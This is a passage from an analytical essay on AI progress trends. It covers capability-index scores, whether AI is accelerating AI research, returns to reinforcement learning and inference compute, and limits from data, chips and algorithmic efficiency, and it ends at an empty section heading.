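Epoch AI's public scores fit this account quite well. OpenAI's best score rose from 137 in September 2024 to 147 in April 2025, then took another twelve months to reach 162. Anthropic's took eleven months to rise from 134 to 147, but little more than eight to rise from 147 to 162. Anthropic might also have covered that second range faster than OpenAI because it could learn from OpenAI's releases. OpenAI's rate over those twelve months was almost exactly the 14 to 15 points a year of reasoning models in general. Its progress did not speed up a second time in that period, though its heaviest use of research agents came later, in the summer of 2026.

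nostalgebraist's explanation is compatible with METR's finding about compute, because a company can move much more of its compute into reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster. The timing is a bigger problem for the explanation, since Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the trend for its models changed slope. The explanation therefore depends on when Anthropic's use of reinforcement learning became large, and METR, which saw those figures, still attributes most of the present pace to AI.

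Part of the bend could also be a one-time jump. The Mythos models are a larger class of Claude model that appeared in spring 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate, but argues that the internal models rule this out. Including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's chart with both a jump and a change of slope, and the slope still rose by a factor of 1.63. dprkay also points out that one of the Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report favours a factor other than AI as the explanation, but Anthropic redacted what that factor was.

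Progress at the frontier can accelerate even if no single company's progress does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year throughout and Anthropic's grew tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose.

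### Progress over time and returns to compute

Capability trends across released models, like the loss curves plotted by date, mix the effects of more compute and better methods. They also include gains from reinforcement learning and from using more compute for each answer. METR (2026) likewise pointed out in July that estimating AI's contribution to research from a capability trend requires estimating the other contributions too.

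Some of the growth in record ECI scores comes directly from inference compute. Many of the record holders are OpenAI's Pro versions, which use more compute on each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.71 and the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 158.67. That 3.04-point difference is more than the recent trend adds in two months.

Benchmark scores can rise in a straight line over time even if returns to compute are steeply diminishing. Suppose that, with methods unchanged, each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, and that compute grows fivefold a year. The score then rises by about 7 points every year, but each year's gain takes five times as much additional compute as the last. If compute grew more slowly, the score would too. Estimating returns to compute therefore requires models that differ in little besides compute.

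Meta released three Llama 3.1 models in July 2024, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. It trained each on about 15 trillion tokens, so their pretraining compute is roughly proportional to their size. They scored 115, 125 and 129 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The middle model used nearly nine times as much compute as the smallest and scored 10 points higher, while the largest used about six times as much as the middle model and scored 3.5 points higher. The gain per tenfold increase in compute seems to fall from about 11 points to under 5. However, the confidence interval for the smallest model's score runs from 104 to 121, so the true difference between these gains could be much smaller or larger.

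Better methods can hide this entirely on a chart of scores by release date. Google's Gemma 4 31B, from April 2026, scored 142, 13 points above the largest Llama 3.1, with about a thirteenth as many parameters. OpenAI's large pretraining run for GPT-4.5 brought a real gain. The model scored 137.63 in February 2025, nearly 9 points above the first GPT-4o. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's far cheaper GPT-4.1 scored 137.54.

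Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, separates the effects of compute and algorithms by expressing capability as "effective compute", meaning training compute multiplied by the savings from better algorithms. On a log scale, the growth rates of the two add up. If training compute supplied half of the earlier growth and hasn't sped up, doubling the total growth rate requires algorithms to improve three times as fast as before. If it supplied a third, they must improve two and a half times as fast. On METR's reading, Anthropic now gets more capability from each additional unit of compute because its methods improved faster, and the exponent of its scaling law could be unchanged.

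### A scale without a natural unit

Calling a trend steady or accelerating also assumes that a one-point gain is the same improvement anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has shown that going from 130 to 140 on the ECI is the same improvement as going from 150 to 160. The ECI's statistical model assumes that equal steps in log-odds are equal steps in capability, much as IQ tests do.

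As dprkay notes, a straight line on the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. The same models could therefore show steady progress on the ECI and explosive acceleration when their time horizons are plotted in hours. Two measures sped up together in 2024, but this is weaker confirmation of acceleration than it seems, because Lewis suspects they may share an artefact. Researchers design new benchmarks around tasks that current models can almost do, and developers train models to do well on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain.

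The choice of scale matters most for estimates of returns. Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that there are sharply diminishing returns behind impressive AI figures, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Under a power law, capability would grow as a small power of the resources used.

But an exponent requires a capability scale with a meaningful zero. Suppose resources grow fivefold in a year while the ECI rises from 150 to 164. The implied exponent is 0.055, which looks very low. If Epoch AI had set every score 100 points lower, the same progress, from 50 to 64, would give 0.15. If capability is measured by time horizon instead, 3.3-fold growth in a year gives 0.74, and tenfold growth gives 1.43, which would mean increasing returns. None of these exponents measures the return to compute alone, because methods also improved during the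 year.

Naam's claim about resources does not depend on how capability is measured. Developers have kept up the trend by spending exponentially more, and a trend that needs this will slow if spending growth slows. Popst argues in a comment on the AI Alignment Forum that the recent acceleration may also be temporary, because companies have been expanding methods that are expensive to scale but started from a very low base. *METR Time Horizons* likewise expected the horizon to grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of the compute budget. The ECI record rose 20 points in the year to November 2026, which shows no such slowdown yet.

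Cotra agrees with Naam that improvements become harder to find, so research effort must keep growing to maintain the same pace of progress. They disagree about whether AI can supply that effort. Naam calculates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cotra estimates that AI already multiplies the work of Anthropic's researchers by about ten, assuming that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in research. METR saw Anthropic's own estimates of algorithmic progress, which could help test both figures, but Anthropic redacted them.

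## Returns on reinforcement learning and inference compute

The reasoning models o1 and o3 far outscored GPT-4o at almost the same pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning can raise scores without lowering that loss because it trains a model to solve problems rather than to predict text. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and the training algorithm makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each answer's score with the average for the same problem. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1 point, the average is 0.25, so a correct answer counts as +0.75 and a wrong one as −0.25, before some rescaling. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, each counts as 0, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

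Much of the gain from reinforcement learning seems to come from methods the model already had. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter base model on 48,000 mathematics problems. For each of 240 questions, they used a language model to sort 16 answers from before training and 16 from after it by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question, though a larger sample from the base model might have included some of these strategies.

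The measured return on reinforcement learning (RL) depends on how many attempts a test allows. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10 percent of the time and another 1 percent of the time, and training changes these rates to 90 percent and zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 5.5 to 45 percent. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, and the trained model only one. Cheng and colleagues often found this pattern, especially in mathematics. But on a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL raised success on a single attempt from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and success within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 percent.

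### What a straight line on the o1 charts costs

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME problems, one against the compute used in training and the other against the compute used to answer. On both charts, the compute axis is logarithmic and accuracy rises in a roughly straight line, so multiplying compute by a given factor adds about the same number of percentage points each time.

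OpenAI's charts of accuracy against RL compute and compute per answer have no numbers on their horizontal axes, but Toby Ord worked out in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that each axis covers a factor of about 100. By his reading, more compute per answer raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent over that range, while more RL raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. The RL line is about half as steep, so a gain that takes 100 times as much compute per answer would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute. The table applies the two slopes, 30 and 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, with both starting at 20 percent.

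| Accuracy | Compute per answer | RL compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 40% | 4.6 | 22 |
| 50% | 10 | 100 |
| 60% | 22 | 460 |
| 70% | 46 | 2,200 |
| 80% | 100 | 10,000 |

The last ten percentage points of accuracy require more than half of the total compute per answer and more than three quarters of the total RL compute. Neither line can stay straight indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent. Ord thinks each is the middle of an S-shaped curve.

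The figure of 10,000 is rounded. A rise from 33 to 66 percent works out to 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, and at that rate the factor would be about 4,300. A chart from the launch of o3 gives some support for 10,000, since accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26 to 88 percent as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

A developer can also spend inference compute on many answers to a problem instead of one long one, and accuracy then depends on how it chooses among them. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 percent of the AIME problems with one answer per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers gave 83 percent, and choosing from 1,000 with a learned scoring function gave 93 percent.

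### Ord's case that cheap gains are running out

Ord argues that RL could scale badly and still produce large gains because it started from almost no compute. If o1's RL used 1 percent as much compute as its pretraining, giving o3 ten times as much RL raised total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining amount. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives a public example of such a low base. The RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, used 3.75 percent as much compute as its pretraining.

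Scaling RL adds much more to total training compute once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, as seemed to be the case with xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. Ten times as much RL then raises the total from 2 units to 11, a factor of 5.5, and each further tenfold increase in RL raises the total nearly tenfold. Ord estimates that matching the gain from the hundredfold increase in pretraining compute between whole GPT generations would take about 1,000 times the inference compute or 1,000,000 times the RL compute. In October 2025, Ord expected perhaps one more jump from a tenfold increase in RL, after which further gains would require large increases in total training compute.

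That would leave longer answers, which developers have to pay for at every use. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tried to measure how much they had already contributed to model performance. Ord compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Ord assumed was its base. Ord drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far below it the older model fell. That gap is the gain at equal length, and the rest of the improvement came from answers up to 30 times as long.

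| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

RL contributed more than the small remainder these shares leave, because, as Ord says, it also taught the model to make good use of long answers. The last column is better read as the part of the improvement that costs money each time someone asks a question. A company can spread the cost of training over more customers, but the total cost of long answers rises as more customers ask questions.

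### Replies to Ord

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agrees that RL works largely by making longer answers useful, but doubts that inference costs stay high. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

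Falling prices address the concern about permanent costs better than the concern about progress. Last year's capability soon becomes cheap, but getting the newest still means paying for long answers. The measurements may also overstate the fall in prices, because many of the cheaper models learned by imitating larger ones. Epoch AI notes that such models do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere.

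The same imitation, called distillation, lets developers reuse a strong model's long answers. They can keep the good ones and train another model on them, which replaces some of the compute used for inference with compute used once in training. Khatri and colleagues prepared their own models for RL in a similar way, training them for about 32 billion tokens on reasoning that had already been written out.

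Another reply is that public models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of RL. For Claude, this problem may favour Ord's conclusion, because if Claude 3.7 Sonnet started from a better base model than Ord assumed, RL produced even less of the gain at equal length. Comparisons between generations are weaker evidence. Ord found that o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on two benchmarks, which would fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL. But OpenAI has not published the ratio, so this comparison can't confirm the rule.

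The slope can also change. Epoch AI points to experiments by Khatri and colleagues in which a better algorithm had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at a much smaller scale than o1. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases in compute needed for the same gain, so Ord's factor of 10,000 would shrink to 100.

Better pretraining also seems to increase the gains from RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where it was practical to vary both pretraining and RL. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used RL on puzzles with known solutions. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and models pretrained on more games also improved faster during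 it. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text behaved the same way.

In the chess experiments, the best allocation of compute also changed as the budget grew. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share rose from 5 to 32 percent along the best-performing path. These models are tiny, but the result is evidence against assuming that a given gain always takes the same amount of RL compute. Ord wrote when pretraining seemed to have stalled. If the falling losses of 2026 reflect better base models, each unit of RL compute should now produce a larger gain than it did for o1.

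### A curve with a ceiling

The best public test of how RL scales comes from Khatri and colleagues, who did the work at Meta and used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In most of their experiments they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding back 1,000. Every 100 steps they had it answer each held-out problem 16 times and recorded the pass rate, the average share of correct answers. They fitted the results with

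R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after an amount of RL compute C, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited training. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain. B, the efficiency term, sets how sharply the curve rises.

For a standard run of the final recipe, ScaleRL, the fit gave a ceiling of 61 percent, a steepness exponent B of 1.92 and a midpoint of about 2,500 GPU-hours. By this formula, the model makes half of its possible gain in 2,500 hours, 79 percent in 5,000, 93 percent in 10,000 and 98 percent in 20,000. Going from 20,000 to 100,000 hours would add at most the remaining 2 percent or so.

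They tested the curve by fitting it to the first 50,000 hours of a larger run, which used a bigger batch of answers at each step, and then continuing the run to 100,000 hours. The later results closely followed the prediction. The prediction was similarly accurate when they extended a run on a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, from 16,000 hours to 45,000. These tests are easier than they sound. Based on the published constants, the first run had already made 93 percent of its possible gain at 50,000 hours and only needed to reach 98 percent by 100,000.

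The choice of curve still mattered. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first run's data from 1,500 to 50,000 hours and got a ceiling of 100 percent, although the pass rate was levelling off near 65 percent. When they left out the data before 5,000 hours, the power law's ceiling fell to 74 percent, while the S-shaped curve gave 64.5 percent both times. With less data, even the S-shaped curve is of little use. Shen and colleagues found that most of their chess runs were too short to reveal a ceiling, so they fitted straight lines on a log axis instead.

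At high compute, the formula of Khatri and colleagues becomes a power law approaching a limit, the same form as the pretraining law with its irreducible loss. Its exponent B is much larger, at 1.92, so a tenfold increase in compute leaves about 1 percent of the remaining distance to the limit. Halving that distance takes about 1.4 times the compute, compared with 49 times to halve the reducible loss in the Chinchilla refit. RL in these experiments made its gains quickly and then levelled off, while pretraining improves slowly over a far wider range of compute.

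The pretraining law compares models that grow larger and train on more text as compute rises, whereas each RL curve follows one model of fixed size as it trains repeatedly on the same problems. An RL curve is therefore more like the loss curve within a single pretraining run, which also flattens.

Several changes raised the ceiling. Allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised it from 61 to 64.5 percent, although the model then needed more than four times the compute to get halfway to the ceiling. Llama 4 Scout had a ceiling of 71 percent and passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute that model had used. Rounding errors also mattered, because they made the software that generated answers and the software that updated the model compute slightly different probabilities. In an early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the last layer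 raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. A developer who had seen the lower ceiling first could easily have mistaken it for the limit of RL.

This may also explain why OpenAI's line was so long. In a standard ScaleRL run, going from half of the possible gain to 90 percent takes only about three times the compute, whereas accuracy on the o3 chart kept rising as compute grew 10,000-fold. If OpenAI kept adding new problems, allowing longer answers and improving its methods, its line could consist of several S-shaped curves, each with a higher ceiling than the last. In that case, the slope Ord measured reflects OpenAI's whole research effort rather than the effect of adding compute with everything else unchanged.

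### When does a longer run stop helping?

Gains from inference compute also plateau, at points that vary widely. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with far more tokens than most evaluations allow. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and software summarized its earlier work when the text grew too long. In half the runs, the model was told whether each answer was right.

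The table shows how much the average score rose from the largest budget in common use to the study's budget. TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro of changes to real software, and Humanity's Last Exam of expert questions in many fields. HealthBench grades replies in medical conversations against doctors' criteria, on its own point scale. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

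| Benchmark | Common budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

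McFadyen and colleagues describe the extra gain on both software benchmarks as small. On TerminalBench, this is mostly because the token budget grew by less than 40 percent, and relative to that increase, scores were rising nearly as fast as on FrontierMath. On HealthBench, a budget 600 times as large made almost no difference.

A curve counted as having levelled off if, over the last doubling of the token budget, it rose at a rate of less than 1 point per tenfold increase. All six models tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on a separate set of 71 cybersecurity challenges were still improving at 50 million. On a simulated network attack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, apparently because Claude Sonnet 4.5 couldn't get any further and Claude Mythos Preview had already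 completed most of the steps.

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept gaining from larger budgets. The study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so the results on one or two of them could change this pattern. Still, newer models also solved more of the hard tasks on TerminalBench and in the cybersecurity challenges. A test with a small budget would miss part of that improvement.

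A model can stop improving long before it runs out of tokens. Without feedback, more than 90 percent of the runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. On TerminalBench, about a third of the runs used up the whole budget. More tokens can't help a model that keeps repeating its answer, but feedback sometimes can. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it wasn't. In real work, software tests can provide such feedback, but someone with an unsolved expert question usually has no answer key.

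Even HealthBench's plateau depends partly on how the model uses its tokens. McFadyen and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it scored above the median. By that measure, one long run succeeded 50 percent of the time. Splitting the same token budget into ten independent runs and keeping the best reply raised this to 78 percent. This gain depends on someone recognizing the best reply, and on HealthBench models often replaced a good reply with a worse one. On FrontierMath, the same split added only 3 points on average, and the three newest models did better with a single long run.

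The study also only partly supports the claim that answers keep getting cheaper. On four of six benchmarks, newer models used fewer output tokens for the tasks they could solve, but they did not use clearly fewer on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Epoch AI's FrontierMath example compared a small model at high effort with a newer one at low effort, while McFadyen and colleagues ran every model at a high setting. Someone who only needs to match an old score can save a great deal by switching to a newer model, but a laboratory trying to set a record will probably spend the savings on longer runs.

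A chart of scores by release date can therefore mislead in either direction. If every model gets the same small token budget, scores may flatten even though newer models would keep improving with more tokens. If each new model gets a larger budget, some of the rise comes from the extra tokens. Separating the effect of the model from the effect of the budget requires running old and new models over the same wide range of budgets. Even then, a flat curve is evidence only about that task and that way of using the tokens.

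## Whether data, chips and efficiency can keep pace

Under a power law, progress stays steady only while the inputs keep multiplying. With the exponent of 0.178 from the Chinchilla refit, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute, and quartering it takes about 2,400 times. Developers have to find enough text and chips for this growth, or methods that need less of both.

### How much text is left

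Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the growth of training sets with the supply of public human-written text. The updated version forecasts that developers will be training on roughly all of that text at some point between 2026 and 2032. This would happen slightly earlier if they overtrain, meaning they give a small model more tokens than is compute-optimal because small models are cheaper to run. In a post with the same title, Epoch AI estimates the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes low-quality text and allows for training on the rest more than once.

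Even a tenfold error in the estimated stock would move the date by only about two years, because demand has grown quickly. In 2024 Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* quoted Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, as saying that the data used in training was growing by 200 percent a year and the data on the internet by about 7 percent. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, released in July 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. If the largest training sets have tripled every year since, they passed 100 trillion tokens in spring 2026 and will reach 300 trillion in spring 2027 and 1,000 trillion in spring 2028.

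An estimate based on compute gives a similar date. A model trained on 300 trillion tokens, at 20 tokens per parameter, would have 15 trillion parameters and take 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train. That is 54 times as much compute as xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and was the largest training run known to Epoch AI in July 2026. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's release, a developer would reach 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP around the start of 2028.

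Running out of text might limit progress only slightly. In the Chinchilla refit, the part of the loss due to limited data is 0.032 at 15 trillion tokens and 0.011 at 300 trillion, so a developer who had used up the stock of text could reduce the loss by only about 0.01 with more. This estimate extends the formula to 200 times Chinchilla's data and assumes that the last trillion tokens are as useful as the first. It also averages over all text, which hides shortages of particular kinds. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) mentions high-quality code, mathematics, medical data and languages other than English, and treats data rather than compute as the real long-run limit because the web grows roughly linearly.

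### Training on the same text again

In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues measured how much a second or a tenth pass over the same text is worth. As *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes the result, up to about four passes did almost as well as fresh text, worthwhile gains continued to about 16, and they ended at around 40. The formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text:

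D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15.4. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the unique text, 16 passes 10.6 times and 40 passes 15.2 times. The limit is 16.4 times, however many passes are made.

The formula never predicts that another pass over the data will raise the loss, but *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) notes that this can happen through overfitting, when a model learns the particular text instead of patterns that carry over to new text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that laws that add a model term to a data term fit repeated data badly, and that a law in which the two terms interact fits much better. They also tried hiding random parts of the input during training, which makes repeated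 text harder to memorize. They estimated that this was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique data. If demand for data triples every year, that gain would cover about three months of growth.

Small experiments suggest other ways to get more from a fixed amount of text. Training one 300-million-parameter model to imitate another of the same size lowered the loss without any additional text. Repetition also seems to work differently after pretraining. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models fine-tuned on written-out reasoning gained more from repeated passes over a small set of examples than from a larger set.

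Much less is known about synthetic data, meaning text that models write for other models to train on. Developers have trained models on artificial textbooks and on web pages rephrased by a model, and the laboratories clearly use such data widely. Rephrasing gives a model new wordings of old facts, so it may work mostly as a less harmful form of repetition. Developers can do better in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. The remaining text then contains information that the model that wrote it did not reliably have. We don't yet know how far either method can extend a stock of 300 trillion tokens. A useful experiment would start with a small collection of excellent text and compare training on it several times with training once on a synthetic expansion that has the same total number of tokens.

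### Chips and the money to buy them

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The product of these two rates is about 5.2, so most of the growth in compute came from larger budgets.

Chip supply is growing more slowly than that. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

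The leading developers have increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled that year. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working stock at the end of 2025. If their combined share started at 20 percent and grew by a third each year, it would reach 40 percent after two and a half years and more than 80 percent after five. After that, their computing power could grow only about as fast as chip production. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

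About a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 came from longer training runs. Epoch AI expects run length to reach a practical limit around 2027, because a developer who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake a run that lasts too long. Construction time is also a constraint, since a gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors who are unsure of the returns won't commit all the money in advance.

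*Slowdown After 2028* estimates what would happen if budgets stopped rising. At the current pace, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which is just about plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which probably isn't unless AI has become far more capable by then. With flat budgets, compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, which the post estimates at 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase expected from 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years.

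The table applies the Chinchilla exponent to different rates of growth. The last column adds an assumption that better methods triple the value of each FLOP every year.

| Annual growth in training compute | Fall in reducible loss per year | Time to halve reducible loss | Same, with methods improving threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× (trend since 2020) | 25% | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 2.5× (recent growth in chip sales) | 15% | 4.2 years | 1.9 years |
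| 1.49× (constant spending) | 7% | 9.8 years | 2.6 years |

Growth in the largest known training runs may already have slowed. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the compute used in the largest run rose about 25-fold, or fourfold a year, but a year later Epoch AI knew of no larger run. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 to estimate that the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. At that rate, the cost about doubled each year, well short of 3.5-fold growth. But laboratories now publish very little about the size of their runs, so larger ones could be missing from the data.

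A smaller final training run also doesn't necessarily mean a shortage of compute. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, while its projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes the smaller run to OpenAI's belief that it didn't have time for a larger one. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Those costs include serving customers, so they aren't training budgets.

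### Do better methods depend on more compute?

The last column of the table makes a shortage of chips look quite mild, but it assumes that methods would go on improving threefold a year if compute stopped growing. Threefold is close to the usual estimates of the current rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three of them: a halving of the compute needed every eight months (2.8-fold a year), Amodei's guess of about fourfold, and a figure of about threefold. Gains like these may explain much of the fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026.

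Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give reasons to doubt this. They looked for the source of an earlier estimate that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Using a small Transformer, the network design behind current language models, they swapped modern components for older ones and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates gave a total gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain from the older design to the modern one was only 7.9 times.

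Most of the missing efficiency seems to come from changes that are worth more at larger scale. Before the Transformer, language models commonly used a design called the LSTM. To reach a reducible loss of 3.4, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer, and to reach 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. This is what one would expect if the two designs have different scaling exponents. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−a) with the old design and as C^(−b) with the new one. The new design then saves a factor of compute that grows as

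C^(1 − a/b)

The saving is the same at every scale if the exponents are equal, but it roughly triples for every thousandfold increase in compute if they are 0.15 and 0.18.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that the switch to Transformers and the later switch from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule account for 88 percent, on a log scale, of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct at 2023 levels of compute. They extrapolated very far, since their largest models had 29 million parameters. If the estimate is roughly right, some of the apparent yearly progress in methods came from the Transformer's advantage growing as compute increased. That part of the progress would not appear if the baseline were an early Transformer instead of an LSTM.

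*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that methods improve only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. Putting that rate into the bottom row of the table raises the time to halve the reducible loss from 2.6 years to 4.5.

### Better data or better models?

An experiment from September 2026 divided the gains differently, between data and model design. Researchers trained models using combinations of public recipes and data sets from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest data set was about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked from Reddit, and the newest was a far larger crawl, filtered by a program trained to recognize useful text. Losses on different data sets aren't comparable, so the researchers used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, the newest data reduced the compute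 needed for a given score 12.0-fold, and the newest recipe 3.7-fold.

Going from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 improved efficiency about 15-fold over the six years, less than the 44-fold that multiplying these factors would give. That is 1.57-fold a year, well below threefold, but the largest training budget tested was a two-millionth of GPT-4's.

The researchers warn against concluding that model design matters little. They think it mainly made large runs possible, by preventing failures that small models never encounter. Data quality, by contrast, may matter less for large models than for small ones, because large models have more capacity to absorb bad text. Strict filtering also leaves fewer unique tokens, so a large run would have to repeat them dozens of times and, according to the formula for repeated data, would gain little from the later passes. Other choices could also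 have affected the result, including the learning rates and the ten benchmarks, which test English and mostly use multiple-choice questions.

If better data did drive much of the past progress, the supply of data is a greater concern. Most of the data sets in the experiment were different selections from the same web crawl, and developers can improve a fixed collection only so far by selecting from it. Further improvement would have to come from synthetic data or text from new sources, which the experiment did not include.

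### Small models that beat large ones

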